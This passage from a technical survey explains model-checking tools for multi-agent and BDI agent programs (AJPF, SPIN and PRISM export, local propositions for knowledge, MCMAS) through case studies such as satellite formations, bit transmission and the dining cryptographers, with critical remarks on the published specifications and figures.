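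Each of these compilers works for only one agent language. Applying the AgentSpeak method to another language would mean encoding that language's states by hand in the checker's input, which Dennis and colleagues call tedious and error-prone. This was a key reason they decided to build interpreters in Java and check the interpreters' own code.

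## Agent Java PathFinder, which checks the agent program itself

Dennis and colleagues built Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extension of the model checker Java PathFinder (JPF), to run their Java interpreters for BDI languages through every choice that can arise. This technique is called program model checking. Beliefs are still stored data, as in MABLE and AgentSpeak, but nobody has to write a second interpreter in Promela.

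### Running a program through all its choices

JPF is a Java virtual machine, a program that executes compiled Java code. Sometimes execution can continue in more than one way, for example when two threads are ready to run or when the program picks a random element from a finite set. An ordinary virtual machine follows only one option, but JPF saves the program's state, follows one option as far as it goes, then returns to the saved state and tries the next. It stops following an option when it reaches a state it has already visited.

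Suppose a search robot's program reads a sensor to check whether a person is nearby, and the code that stands in for the sensor returns yes or no at random. JPF runs the program with both results, whereas an ordinary run uses only one.

JPF can abandon a branch only if it recognises a state it has already visited. A counter of elapsed steps would make every state look new, so AJPF's developers tag such variables for JPF to ignore. They also mark some stretches of code as atomic, which stops JPF from trying different thread orders inside them. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, measured the benefit on an agent that has to pick up an object. Plain JPF visited 11,080 states in about seven minutes, while AJPF visited 11 in four seconds.

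### The layers above Java PathFinder

The Agent Infrastructure Layer, which sits between JPF and the agent languages, is a set of Java classes for the features that BDI languages share. It includes belief bases, plans, intentions and messages, as well as typical steps of an agent's reasoning cycle, such as perceiving, selecting an intention and finding a plan. A developer builds an interpreter by putting these steps in order and adding any that are missing. Dennis and colleagues report interpreters for GWENDOLEN, GOAL, SAAPL and ORWELL. The SAAPL interpreter took about a week to write and debug, and the GOAL interpreter took about two.

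AJPF checks LTL formulas with the automaton method. A controller runs one reasoning cycle of an agent, then advances a Büchi automaton for the negated specification. It needs only a way to run each agent's cycle and a way to test its beliefs, goals and so on, so one system can contain agents written in different languages. Dennis and colleagues verified a system with agents written in GWENDOLEN, GOAL and SAAPL.

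The controller normally tests the formula only at the end of a cycle, so it misses a belief that appears and disappears within a cycle. The specification language also has no "next" operator, partly because it is unclear what should count as the next step of a BDI program.

### How AJPF evaluates each predicate

The specification language adds five predicates to LTL. (AJPF writes G for goals, but here G means "always".)

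| Predicate | True in a state if |
| --- | --- |
| B(a, f) | f follows from agent a's beliefs, according to a's language |
| Goal(a, f) | f is one of a's goals |
| I(a, f) | f is one of a's goals and a has selected a plan for it |
| A(a, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and a took it |
| P(f) | f is perceptible in the environment, whether or not any agent has perceived it |

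For example, when an agent a commits to cleaning a room, the shared layer stores this as an intention with a "no plan yet" marker, so Goal(a, clean) is true and I(a, clean) is false. Once the interpreter replaces the marker with the steps "go to the room" and "vacuum it", both formulas are true.

The first version of B was a plain look-up in the belief base. The later one also applies rules in the style of the programming language Prolog. For example, a search robot may have a rule that the area is empty if there is no square that it doesn't believe to be empty. Once it has stored "empty" for every square on its grid, B(robot, area_empty) is true, although area_empty is not in its belief base. (The rule treats missing beliefs as false, so a robot with no beliefs about squares at all would also believe that the area is empty.)

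As with AgentSpeak, f must be atomic, which excludes beliefs about the future or about other agents' beliefs. A rule can partly avoid this restriction by naming a compound condition, as area_empty does.

Each language can replace the default tests with its own, so in a system that mixes languages, B(a, f) and B(b, f) may use different definitions of belief within the same formula.

### Contract Net and the cleaning robots again

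One of Dennis and colleagues' case studies is a simple version of the Contract Net protocol. A manager contacts the other agents in turn, an agent volunteers if it can do the task, and the manager accepts the first offer. They checked six specifications on a system with three agents and one task, g:

| Specification | States |
| --- | --- |
| Agent 2 or agent 3 eventually has the goal g | 79 |
| Agent 2 or agent 3 eventually intends g | 79 |
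| g is eventually perceptible in the environment | 106 |
| Agent 1, the manager, eventually believes g | 152 |
| Whenever agent 2 has the goal g, it eventually performs g | 281 |
| Whenever agent 3 has the goal of responding to the manager, eventually agent 2 believes it has been awarded g or agent 3 acts | 294 |

The program is the same each time, but the search can stop exploring a branch once an "eventually" property has been satisfied. This probably explains the order of the first four rows, since an agent must adopt the task before it gets done, and the manager finds out last. Adding agents causes the usual state explosion.

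They also translated the AgentSpeak cleaning robots into GWENDOLEN and checked the specification that had taken SPIN about a minute. AJPF took nine hours. It visited only 23,655 states but spent more than a second on each, because a single step of the agent takes many Java instructions. The older AgentSpeak tool had taken more than 18 hours with JPF. JPF had become faster in the meantime, so the two times are hard to compare, but supporting several languages does not seem to have made checking slower.

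### Satellites with arbitrary perceptions

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applies AJPF to software for satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. A conventional control system steers each satellite. A second program turns continuous readings into discrete beliefs, so that a drop in fuel pressure can become "thruster x is broken". A GWENDOLEN agent then decides what to do.

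AJPF checks only this agent. The researchers replaced everything else with code that supplies beliefs and messages at random, and JPF explores every combination that code can produce. They worked out which beliefs and messages were possible by reading the programs that normally send them.

Most of the specifications state an assumption about the environment and what follows from it. These three were all true:

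| Agent | Specification | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One satellite, no thruster failures | If it gets a plan whenever it asks for one, and always believes it is in position some time after executing a plan, it eventually believes it is maintaining its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | If it gets a plan whenever it asks for one, it eventually believes that it is maintaining its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
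| Leader of four satellites | If every satellite responds when told its position, then whenever the leader believes they form a square, it later believes they form a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

AJPF exposed missing plans in software that had already been tested in simulation and on physical hardware. For example, the agent had no plan for what to do if it learned of another broken thruster after aborting a manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again.

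One of the published safety specifications is meant to require that the leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once, but the printed formula is weaker. It requires at most that if the leader believes satellite 1 is on the left, it does not believe that the satellite is *both* in the middle and on the right. A leader that assigned the satellite to the left and the middle would satisfy the formula.

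### Verified decisions, unverified effects

Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects. In a smaller example from the same paper, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares, the robot eventually believes it is in that square. This does not guarantee that the robot actually visits every square.

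However, the robot's program adds the belief that the robot is in a square just before it sends the command to move there. If the motors did not work, the robot would stay where it was and still acquire all nine beliefs, so the specification would be true.

To show that the robot actually finds the person, the researchers add three assumptions:

1. The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
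2. The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
3. The person does not move.

An automated theorem prover then derives the conclusion from these assumptions and the property AJPF verified. The second assumption is strictly false while the robot is moving, because the belief comes first. But the assumptions are at least explicit, so an engineer can question them. In a detailed model of the world, they would be hidden in the code.

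The same gap affects safety. Dennis and colleagues propose replacing "nothing bad ever happens" with G B ¬bad, which they paraphrase as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". That paraphrase means G ¬B bad, which is the version AJPF can express, because f must be atomic. This version is much easier to satisfy, since an agent whose sensors have all failed may never believe that anything bad has happened.

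Arbitrary perceptions have an advantage over a detailed model, because a specification that is true for every combination of inputs is also true for the combinations that occur in reality. A failure is less conclusive, because the inputs that caused it may be impossible. In a cruise-control example, AJPF considers inputs in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, though even these inputs could occur if a sensor were faulty.

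In practice, the inputs were restricted to keep the search manageable. The satellite's perceptions change only when the agent acts, so the results do not cover a thruster that fails while the agent is deliberating. One specification about repairing thrusters could be checked only with failures of thruster x, because the automaton became too large when the other two thrusters could also fail. The paper lists the inputs used for each result.

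### Exploring once and checking with SPIN

AJPF spends most of its time executing the interpreter, and it repeats this work for every specification. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster therefore separate exploring the program from checking the formula. Hunter and colleagues had already used JPF in this way for Brahms, another agent language.

In the first stage, AJPF runs the program through all its choices without checking a formula. It numbers the states, records which can follow which, and notes whether predicates such as B(lead, bad) are true in each state. In the second stage, it exports the resulting state graph to another checker. For SPIN, each state becomes a labelled point in a Promela program, with assignments to Boolean variables and jumps to the next states. B(lead, bad) is one of those variables, so SPIN can evaluate it without supporting belief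 operators.

Dennis and colleagues compared the two methods on a satellite leader. Specification 1 is that the leader never believes something bad has happened. The later specifications make this conditional on more and more assumptions. One such assumption is that whenever the leader has told a satellite its position, the leader eventually believes the satellite is maintaining that position.

| Specification | AJPF alone | Exploration for export | SPIN | Two stages together |
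| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s | 11 min 21 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s | 15 min 37 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s | 22 min 10 s |
| 6 | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s | 22 min 27 s |

For a single specification, exporting saves almost no time. Dennis, Fisher and Webster describe an earlier version of the experiment in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, where exporting cut the time for specification 5 from 9 min 22 s to 8 min 37 s. In both versions, AJPF alone ran out of stack space while building the automaton for specification 6, which SPIN handled easily.

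Reusing the graph saves the most time. Checking the first five specifications separately with AJPF took about 80 minutes. A single exploration that records all the necessary predicates took 22 minutes, and SPIN then checked all six specifications in little more than a minute in total.

This approach has two drawbacks. A graph meant for several specifications has to be complete, so AJPF can no longer abandon a branch once an "eventually" property has been satisfied on it. And if the software needs safety certification, the certifying authority may have to approve SPIN as well as AJPF.

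### Adding probabilities with PRISM

The second stage can also use a checker that accepts other kinds of formulas. PRISM, for example, works on transition systems with a probability on each transition, and can calculate the probability that a temporal formula is true. To supply these probabilities, Dennis and colleagues wrote a Java class that chooses among options with given probabilities. In an ordinary run, the class picks one option at random, but under AJPF the search follows every option and labels each branch with its probability.

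One example is an unmanned aircraft whose sensor detects an impending collision 90 percent of the time. The specification is that whenever a collision is perceptible, the aircraft eventually takes evasive action. PRISM calculates a probability of 0.9 for this property. The formula uses P(collision) rather than a belief, so it covers the cases where the sensor fails and the agent never learns of the danger. AJPF alone could check only that the aircraft evades if it believes there will be a collision, which does not account for sensor failures.

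The answer, 0.9, is the sensor's reliability, and the researchers use it to confirm that the translation works. The earlier paper reports a less obvious result. When a navigation system may also tell the aircraft to land or change its heading, the probability that the aircraft evades a perceptible collision falls to 30 percent.

With PRISM, the result thus accounts for part of the environment again, but someone has to supply the probabilities, and the result is only as accurate as they are. It also still describes only what the agent decided, so "evade" means that the agent took that action, and the aircraft may still have hit the obstacle.

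### Later checkers for GOAL and GWENDOLEN

Yang and Holvoet criticise AJPF for exploring the whole state space again for every specification, and they question whether its interpreters are faithful to the original languages. The two-stage method largely answers the first objection. The second is harder to dismiss, because Dennis and colleagues implemented a variant of GOAL and did not prove it equivalent to the original. They also acknowledge that a language's standard interpreter is often faster and more up to date than theirs. If a developer deploys the agent on the standard interpreter, it runs on a different interpreter from the one used in verification, as with the AgentSpeak translation.

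Yang and Holvoet's own checker for vGOAL, a language based on GOAL, also works in two stages. It first builds a graph of states, where a state consists of every agent's beliefs and current goals. It finds each state's successors by calling the same procedure that the vGOAL interpreter uses to make the agents' decisions. It then exports the graph to NuSMV or, if actions have probabilities, to the probabilistic checker Storm.

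They argue that Storm is much faster than PRISM, citing 0.14 seconds for Storm against the 1.3 seconds PRISM needed for an aircraft model with 98 states. This comparison means little, because PRISM also took 1.3 seconds for models with 16 and 408 states, and Dennis and colleagues attribute most of that time to fixed overheads. For the largest model, AJPF's exploration took 19 seconds, so a faster second stage would have saved little of the total time.

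Another checker uses GOAL's interpreter directly and has its own search procedure. According to Yang and Holvoet, it was faster than AJPF on a simple block-stacking problem, but its developers tested it only on single agents.

AJPF remains in use for GWENDOLEN. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because AJPF can check the code that will run in operation before it runs, without slowing the agent down. It also suggests translating the verified formulas into natural language, so that people without formal training can compare them with the system's requirements. Its example is that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A translation that left out "believe" would say that the agent eventually reaches the goal, which AJPF had not checked.

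## Replacing knowledge with local propositions

The AgentSpeak compilers and AJPF can look up an agent's beliefs because its program stores them, but no variable stores what an agent knows in the sense computed from local states. However, whether an agent knows p depends only on its local state, so there is always a condition on that state that is true exactly when the agent knows p. Once an engineer has found this condition, SPIN can check it in place of the operator K. *Knowledge and the Logic of Local Propositions* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses, 1998) developed the underlying theory, and *Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2002) used it to reduce formulas about knowledge to LTL.

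### Knowledge as a true local proposition

A proposition is local to agent a if its truth depends only on a's local state. States that a cannot tell apart agree on such a proposition, so a can always determine whether it is true. In the six-state system with two runs, under the observational reading, a sees only the bit o. It has two local states, which allow four local propositions:

| Local proposition | States where it is true | Does it imply p in every reachable state? |
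| --- | --- | --- |
| true | all six | no |
| o = 0 | s0, s2, t0, t1, t2 | no |
| o = 1 | s1 | yes |
| false | none | yes, trivially |

Agent a knows φ in a state exactly when some proposition local to a is true there and implies φ in every reachable state. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Su (2002), in *Modal Logics with a Linear Hierarchy of Local Propositional Quantifiers*, write this as a formula:

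Kₐ φ ≡ ∃ₐψ (ψ ∧ □(ψ → φ))

Here ∃ₐ ranges over the propositions local to a, and □ means "in every state of the model". At s1, the proposition o = 1 is true and implies p, so a knows p. In every other state, the only true local propositions are o = 0 and "true". Neither implies p, so a does not know p.

This definition is equivalent to the one that uses alternatives. If φ is true in all of a's alternatives, then "a is in its present local state" is a local proposition that is true now and implies φ. Conversely, suppose a local proposition ψ is true now and implies φ everywhere. Since a has the same local state in every alternative, ψ is true there too, and therefore so is φ.

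With two independent agents, a logic that can quantify over local propositions is as powerful as second-order predicate logic, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula has a model. Model checking avoids this problem because the model is given. An agent with k local states has just 2^k local propositions.

### From a knowledge formula to LTL

Suppose the specification is p → F Kₐ p, "if the system takes run 1, a eventually knows that it did". The reduction has three steps:

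1. **Find a candidate.** The user looks for a condition ψ on the variables a observes that could be how a finds out that p is true. Here, the candidate is o = 1. A condition on observed variables is automatically local.
2. **Check the implication.** SPIN checks G(o = 1 → p), which is true because o = 1 only at s1.
3. **Substitute.** The specification becomes p → F(o = 1), which SPIN can also check. It is true on run 1, which passes through s1, and on run 2, where p is false.

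In the second step, SPIN checks the implication on every run from every initial state. This covers all of a's alternatives, which a temporal search from the current state does not, and excludes unreachable states.

Agent a can also know facts about the future. For example, Kₐ X q means "a knows that the system will have reached its final state in one step". To replace this formula, the user can again try o = 1. SPIN then checks G(o = 1 → X q), which is true because s2 follows s1.

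Users need only consider conditions on observed variables because, as Su points out, every proposition local to an agent is equivalent to such a condition in all reachable states. For example, "the system is on run 1 and has taken one step" refers to two things agent a cannot observe, but it is true in the same reachable state as o = 1.

### Why a negation needs the weakest proposition

The implication check shows that a knows p whenever ψ is true, but not that ψ is true whenever a knows p. The converse is not needed for p → F Kₐ p, because if o = 1 eventually holds, then a eventually knows p.

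The same reasoning works whenever K occurs positively, meaning under an even number of negations, counting the left side of an implication as one negation. Replacing K with something stronger can then only make the specification harder to satisfy. So if the new formula passes, the original does too, but a failure may only mean that the candidate was too strong. For example, the proposition "false" also passes the implication check, but p → F false fails on run 1.

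Under a negation, a candidate that is too strong gives a wrong result instead of an inconclusive one. Take the secrecy specification G ¬Kₐ p, "a never knows p". If the user replaces Kₐ p with "false", the formula becomes G ¬false, and SPIN reports that this holds, even though a knows p at s1. If the user replaces Kₐ p with o = 1, the formula becomes G ¬(o = 1), and SPIN correctly prints run 1 as a counterexample.

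The user therefore needs the weakest local proposition that implies p, the one true in the most states. It always exists, because if two local propositions each imply p, joining them with "or" gives another that does. It is true exactly where agent a knows p, so it can replace Kₐ p anywhere in a formula.

To confirm that o = 1 is the weakest, the user has to consider the only local state it leaves out, o = 0. SPIN checks G(o = 0 → p) and immediately refutes it with t0, where a sees a 0 and p is false. The user wants this check to fail, because the counterexample proves that a does not know p when o = 0. The user can then write ¬(o = 1) in a longer specification to express that a does not know p.

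Whether a result still holds after engineers remove behaviours from a system also depends on the kind of occurrence. If they delete run 2, the implication G(o = 1 → p) and the specification p → F(o = 1) both remain true, so the positive result about knowledge still holds. But the weakest proposition changes from o = 1 to "true", so ¬(o = 1) no longer means that agent a does not know p.

### The bit transmission problem

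Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's case study is the bit transmission problem, in which a sender S has to get one bit to a receiver R over a channel that can lose messages. They implemented a system for it in Promela and used SPIN to establish properties that combine time and knowledge.

A small version shows how the reduction handles nested knowledge. S keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. R waits for the bit, then keeps sending acknowledgements. S observes the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived (ack). R observes only whether it has received nothing, a 0 (got0) or a 1 (got1). Each value of the bit has three reachable situations: R has nothing, R has the bit but S has no acknowledgement, or R has the bit and S has an acknowledgement.

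The specification "whenever S has an acknowledgement, it knows that R knows the bit" is

G(ack → K_S(K_R bit=0 ∨ K_R bit=1))

The reduction starts with the innermost operators. SPIN first confirms G(got0 → bit=0) and G(got1 → bit=1), so got0 can replace R's knowledge that bit=0, and got1 its knowledge that bit=1. The formula becomes G(ack → K_S(got0 ∨ got1)). The obvious candidate to replace K_S(got0 ∨ got1) is ack, and SPIN confirms G(ack → got0 ∨ got1), because R sends an acknowledgement only after it has received the bit. Substituting ack leaves G(ack → ack), which is trivially true, so SPIN has to check only the implications.

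With the same replacements, the property that S *eventually* knows that R knows the bit becomes F ack. It fails on a run where the channel loses every message, but it holds if the specification assumes that messages sent repeatedly eventually get through.

Adding one more level of knowledge gives the specification that R never knows that S knows that R knows the bit. It contains a negation, so every replacement must be the weakest. The replacements for the two inner operators meet this requirement. When R has received nothing, the bit could be either value, so R knows the bit only when got0 or got1 is true. When S has no acknowledgement, R may have received nothing, so ack is the weakest replacement for K_S. These replacements reduce the specification to G ¬K_R ack. In each of R's three local states, S may still have no acknowledgement, so R never knows ack. The weakest replacement for K_R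 ack is therefore "false", which makes the specification true.

Similarly, a fact is common knowledge in a group when some proposition that is local to *every* member is true and implies the fact. In this protocol, the only propositions local to both S and R are "true" and "false", because the agents' uncertainty links all six reachable situations. When S has the acknowledgement, R cannot rule out that S lacks it. If S lacked it, S could not rule out that R has nothing. If R had nothing, R could not rule out the other value of the bit. The value of the bit therefore never becomes common knowledge, however many acknowledgements arrive.

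### Who finds the propositions

Su objects that van der Hoek and Wooldridge do not say how to find the local propositions, so a person must still supply them for verification. A second objection is that their proposition need only match the agent's knowledge at the point being checked, so another point may need a different proposition.

The second problem is easy to reproduce in the bit protocol. On runs where the bit is 0, "the bit is 0 and ack" is true exactly when S knows that R knows the bit. It is never true on runs where the bit is 1, although S can have this knowledge there too. Suppose the specification is that S stops sending once it knows that R knows the bit. If this proposition replaces the knowledge condition, the specification holds trivially on every run where the bit is 1, so SPIN would pass a sender that never stops on those runs. The weakest proposition, ack, is correct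 on all runs.

For a finite system under the observational reading, a program can find the weakest proposition automatically. For each of a's local states, it has SPIN check G(ℓ → φ), where ℓ is the proposition that a is in that state. The weakest proposition is the disjunction of the ℓs that pass. In the six-state system this takes two checks, one for each value of o, and gives o = 1. The procedure also works when φ contains temporal operators, and it handles nested knowledge operators by replacing the innermost first. But an agent that observes n bits can have 2^n local states, so twenty bits could require more than a million SPIN runs for a single knowledge operator.

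Su's own method treats all the local states at once. It first computes a Boolean formula for the set of reachable states. If φ has no temporal operators, the replacement for Kₐ φ is then:

for all values of the variables a does not observe: reachable → φ

In the six-state system, the hidden variables are the run and the step. When o = 1, the only reachable combination is run 1 at step 1, where p is true, but when o = 0, run 2 at step 0 is reachable and p is false there. Removing the hidden variables leaves o = 1, the same proposition the user had to guess.

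If φ has temporal operators, Su adds a variable for each temporal subformula to mark where that subformula is true, and quantifies over these variables as well. This reduction is PSPACE-complete, but Su expected BDDs to make it practical. In 2004 the only prototype was unfinished, and Su reported no experiments. Later checkers such as MCMAS routinely compute the states where an agent knows a fact.

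Automatic computation thus answers Su's objection in principle, but less completely for someone who wants to keep using SPIN. SPIN does not build a Boolean formula for the reachable states, so its user must either guess the local proposition or run many checks to find it. Guessing is still safer here than it is for beliefs, where a wrong link drawn by hand may never be detected. SPIN can test whether a proposed local proposition implies φ and whether it leaves out a local state where the agent knows φ.

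For the other readings of knowledge, searching the existing variables is not enough. Under the clock reading, a knows q in the six-state system once at least two steps have passed, but this condition depends on a clock that the model does not contain. The engineer can add a counter that a observes and that stops at 2. Under perfect recall, the engineer may need to add variables that record what the agent has seen, and has to work out how much of the past to record.

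## MCMAS and the symbolic checking of knowledge from local states

Franco Raimondi and Alessio Lomuscio developed MCMAS, a model checker for knowledge that can compute the conditions a SPIN user has to guess. It keeps the CTL labelling algorithm and adds a procedure for each knowledge operator. They describe these procedures and try them on two examples. The input to MCMAS is an interpreted system, a model in which every global state is made up of the agents' local states.

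### Interpreted systems

An interpreted system consists of n agents and an environment, which represents everything outside the agents, such as a communication channel. Each agent i has four components. The last column gives them for the sender in the bit transmission problem:

| Component | Notation | The sender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local states | Lᵢ | the bit (0 or 1), and whether an acknowledgement has arrived |
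| Actions | Actᵢ | send 0, send 1, do nothing |
| Protocol: the actions allowed in each local state | Pᵢ: Lᵢ → sets of actions | send the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, then do nothing |
| Evolution function: the next local state | tᵢ: Lᵢ × L_E × Act₁ × … × Actₙ × Act_E → Lᵢ | record an acknowledgement if the receiver sends one and the channel delivers it |

The environment E has the same four components. In the bit transmission problem, its action determines whether messages get through in both directions, one, or neither.

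A global state is a tuple g = (l₁, …, lₙ, l_E) with one local state for each agent and one for the environment. At every step, the agents and the environment each pick an action that their own protocol allows, and all the local states change at the same time. The system's definition also includes a set I of initial global states and a list of the facts true in each global state. G is the set of global states that the system can reach from I.

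Write lᵢ(g) for agent i's part of g. The accessibility relation is then

g ~ᵢ g′ if and only if lᵢ(g) = lᵢ(g′)

and Kᵢ φ is true at g if φ is true at every g′ in G with g ~ᵢ g′. This is the observational reading of knowledge.

The engineer does not have to specify this relation separately, because it follows from the description of the system's behaviour, which the engineer has to write anyway. The protocol also provides a partial check on that description. Its only input is the local state, so an engineer who leaves out something the agent acts on cannot write the protocol correctly. This check does not cover information that the agent has but never acts on. Leaving that information out does not affect the system's behaviour, but the agent in the model then knows less than the real one.

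MCMAS reads interpreted systems written in a language called ISPL. An ISPL file lists each agent's variables, actions, protocol and evolution rules, followed by the formulas to check. The formulas are in CTL extended with operators for the knowledge of agents and groups.

### Computing the reachable states

MCMAS encodes every component of the system as a Boolean function and stores it as a BDD. An agent with |Lᵢ| local states needs log₂|Lᵢ| bits, rounded up. In the six-state system with two runs, agent a has two local states, o = 0 and o = 1, so it needs one bit. The environment stores the run and the step, which have six combinations, so it needs three bits.

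The tool next builds the temporal relation. It links g to g′ if some combination of actions leads from g to g′ and every agent's protocol allows its part of that combination. The reachable states are the least fixpoint of

τ(Q) = I ∪ {g : the temporal relation links some state in Q to g}

The computation starts from the empty set. In the example, the first round gives s0 and t0, the second adds s1 and t1, the third adds s2 and t2, and the fourth adds nothing.

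### The procedure for knowledge

Write SAT(φ) for the set of reachable states where φ is true. MCMAS computes it from the smallest subformulas upwards, using the standard CTL procedures for the temporal operators. For Kᵢ φ it takes three steps:

1. Take X, the reachable states where φ is false.
2. Find Y, all the reachable states that i cannot tell apart from some state in X.
3. Return the reachable states that are not in Y.

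To evaluate Kₐ p in the six-state system, the procedure starts with X = {t0, t1, t2}. Agent a sees a 0 in all three states, so Y also contains s0 and s2. This leaves s1 as the only state where a knows p.

A CTL checker handles AX φ in the same way, by finding the states with a successor where φ is false and returning the rest. Only the relation differs, so the procedure for knowledge can use the same BDD operations. Su's formula in the previous section keeps the observations for which φ holds under all reachable values of the hidden variables. MCMAS computes the same set by removing the observations for which some reachable value makes φ false.

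The result is an ordinary set of states, so the tool can evaluate formulas that nest knowledge and time in any order. In *Towards symbolic model checking for multi-agent systems via OBDD'S*, Raimondi and Lomuscio prove by induction on the formula that the algorithm returns exactly the states where the formula is true.

Common knowledge requires a fixpoint, because a chain of links can have any length. In the version Lomuscio and Penczek give, the procedure starts with the states where φ is false and repeatedly adds every state that some member of the group cannot tell apart from a state already in the set. When no more states can be added, it returns the remaining reachable states.

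In the carriage example from the first section, the fact "the carriage is not at position 2" is false only at q2. Robot 1 cannot distinguish q2 from q0, so the procedure adds q0. Robot 2 cannot distinguish q0 from q1, so it adds q1 as well. No states remain, and the fact is therefore never common knowledge between the robots.

The loop printed in Raimondi and Lomuscio's 2005 paper instead keeps a state if *some* linked state satisfies φ, although their definition requires *every* linked state to satisfy it. On the carriage example, the loop would return all three states, including q2, where the fact is false. This is probably a misprint that did not affect the tool. Their experiments don't show which version the tool used, because the only common knowledge formula they report is true under both.

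### Bit transmission with a faulty receiver

For the first experiment, Raimondi and Lomuscio divide each agent's local states into allowed and faulty ones. They then model two receivers, one that may fail to acknowledge a bit it has received and one that may acknowledge a bit that has not arrived. After such a mistake, the receiver stays in a faulty local state that records it.

The specification is the one from the previous section, that whenever the sender S has an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver R knows the bit:

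AG(ack → K_S(K_R bit=0 ∨ K_R bit=1))

A second version replaces K_S with the operator K̂, which expresses what S knows assuming that R is working correctly. K̂ φ is true if φ is true in every alternative where R's local state is allowed.

| Specification | R may fail to acknowledge | R may acknowledge too early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With ordinary knowledge | true | false |
| Assuming that R works correctly | true | true |

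This property still holds if the receiver sometimes fails to acknowledge, because any acknowledgement that does arrive shows that R has the bit. If R may acknowledge too early, S can no longer rule out that R has received nothing. But R is in a faulty state in that case, so K̂ excludes this possibility.

Raimondi and Lomuscio conclude that S retains a particular form of knowledge whichever fault occurs. This form is weak, because K̂ φ can be true when φ is false. If R has acknowledged too early, the actual state is not among those K̂ quantifies over. S then "knows", on the assumption that R works, that R knows the bit, although R has received nothing. K̂ φ is equivalent to the ordinary knowledge formula K_S(R is in an allowed state → φ), so the operator is a convenient abbreviation that adds no expressive power. The condition in this formula matters if a user wants S to act on the knowledge.

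MCMAS checked each formula in about 0.05 seconds on a 1.2 GHz PC. The paper gives the model's size as roughly four million, but that is the square of the number of combinations of local states and actions. The model has at most 80 global states with one receiver and 96 with the other, so the experiment tests whether the verdicts are right but is a weak test of speed.

### The dining cryptographers

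The second experiment uses a protocol by David Chaum for sending a message anonymously. Three cryptographers have had dinner, and someone has paid the bill. They want to find out whether one of them or their employer paid, without revealing which cryptographer it was if one of them did. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he can see landed the same way or differently, but if he paid, he says the opposite.

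If nobody lies, the number of "different" announcements is even, since each coin is part of two comparisons. One lie makes it odd, so an odd count means that a cryptographer paid. For the first cryptographer, the specification is

(odd ∧ ¬paid₁) → AX(K₁(paid₂ ∨ paid₃) ∧ ¬K₁ paid₂ ∧ ¬K₁ paid₃)

Raimondi and Lomuscio also model a version in which the first cryptographer may say the opposite of what he should. They report these verdicts:

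| Specification | System | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the count is odd and 1 did not pay, 1 then knows that 2 or 3 paid, but not which | correct | true |
| If a cryptographer paid, the count will be odd | correct | true |
| If the count is even, it is then common knowledge that none of them paid | correct | true |
| If the count is odd and 2 did not pay, 2 then knows that 1 or 3 paid, but not which | 1 may be faulty | false |
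| The same, assuming that 1 and 3 work correctly | 1 may be faulty | true |

(In the last two formulas the paper prints "2 paid". A payer knows that nobody else paid, so the final verdict makes sense only with "2 did not pay".)

The 2005 tool checks that a formula is true in every reachable state, so no formula in the table begins with AG. At the start of a run nobody has spoken, so the count is neither odd nor even, and the first formula is true under any protocol. Checking it only in that state would therefore not test the protocol. Lomuscio and Penczek's 2015 version of MCMAS evaluates formulas at the initial state, and they put AG in front of the first formula.

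The anonymity result is weaker than it looks because the model's cryptographers observe less than real ones would. Each one's local state records whether the two coins he sees match, whether he paid, and whether the count is odd or even. A real cryptographer also sees the coins themselves and hears who said what. Leaving this information out does not affect the announcements, because the protocol does not need it, but it makes ignorance easier to achieve. For a secrecy check, the local state should include everything the observer could use.

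Chaum's protocol would pass that stricter test. Suppose cryptographer 2 paid. If cryptographer 3 had paid instead, and the coin between them had landed the other way, all three announcements would have been unchanged. Cryptographer 1 cannot see that coin, so he cannot work out who paid even from a complete transcript. Checking the published model cannot establish this, because its cryptographers do not have the transcript.

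### How large a system MCMAS can check

The number of cryptographers can be increased, so Raimondi and Lomuscio also used the protocol to measure performance:

| Cryptographers | Boolean variables | Memory | Building the model | Checking one formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 46 | 4.4 MB | 1.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 76 | 5.6 MB | 18.7 s | 0.1 s |
| 6 | 90 | 7.1 MB | 125.9 s | 0.2 s |
| 7 | 104 | 7.5 MB | 649 s | 0.1 s |
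| 8 | 120 | 230 MB | 9,643 s | 1 s |

Building the BDDs for the system and its reachable states takes almost all the time, and evaluating knowledge then takes very little. The jump between seven and eight cryptographers occurred because the BDD library failed to find a compact variable order in reasonable time.

Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, write that the model for eight cryptographers has about 10³⁶ states. That figure is 2¹²⁰, the number of assignments to 120 Boolean variables, which include the actions and two copies of the global state, one for each end of a transition. A single global state takes only 52 bits. Far fewer states are reachable, because the payer and the coins determine the rest of the run. Nine possible payers and 256 possible coin outcomes give 2,304 short runs, so there should be only thousands of reachable states.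 A program that listed them one by one could probably have handled this example.

In their 2015 chapter, Lomuscio and Penczek estimate that MCMAS can normally handle around 10¹² reachable states, depending on the example, and that the number of possible states can exceed 10³⁰. By then, MCMAS could produce counterexamples, and users had applied it to web services, cache-coherence protocols, diagnosis and security protocols.

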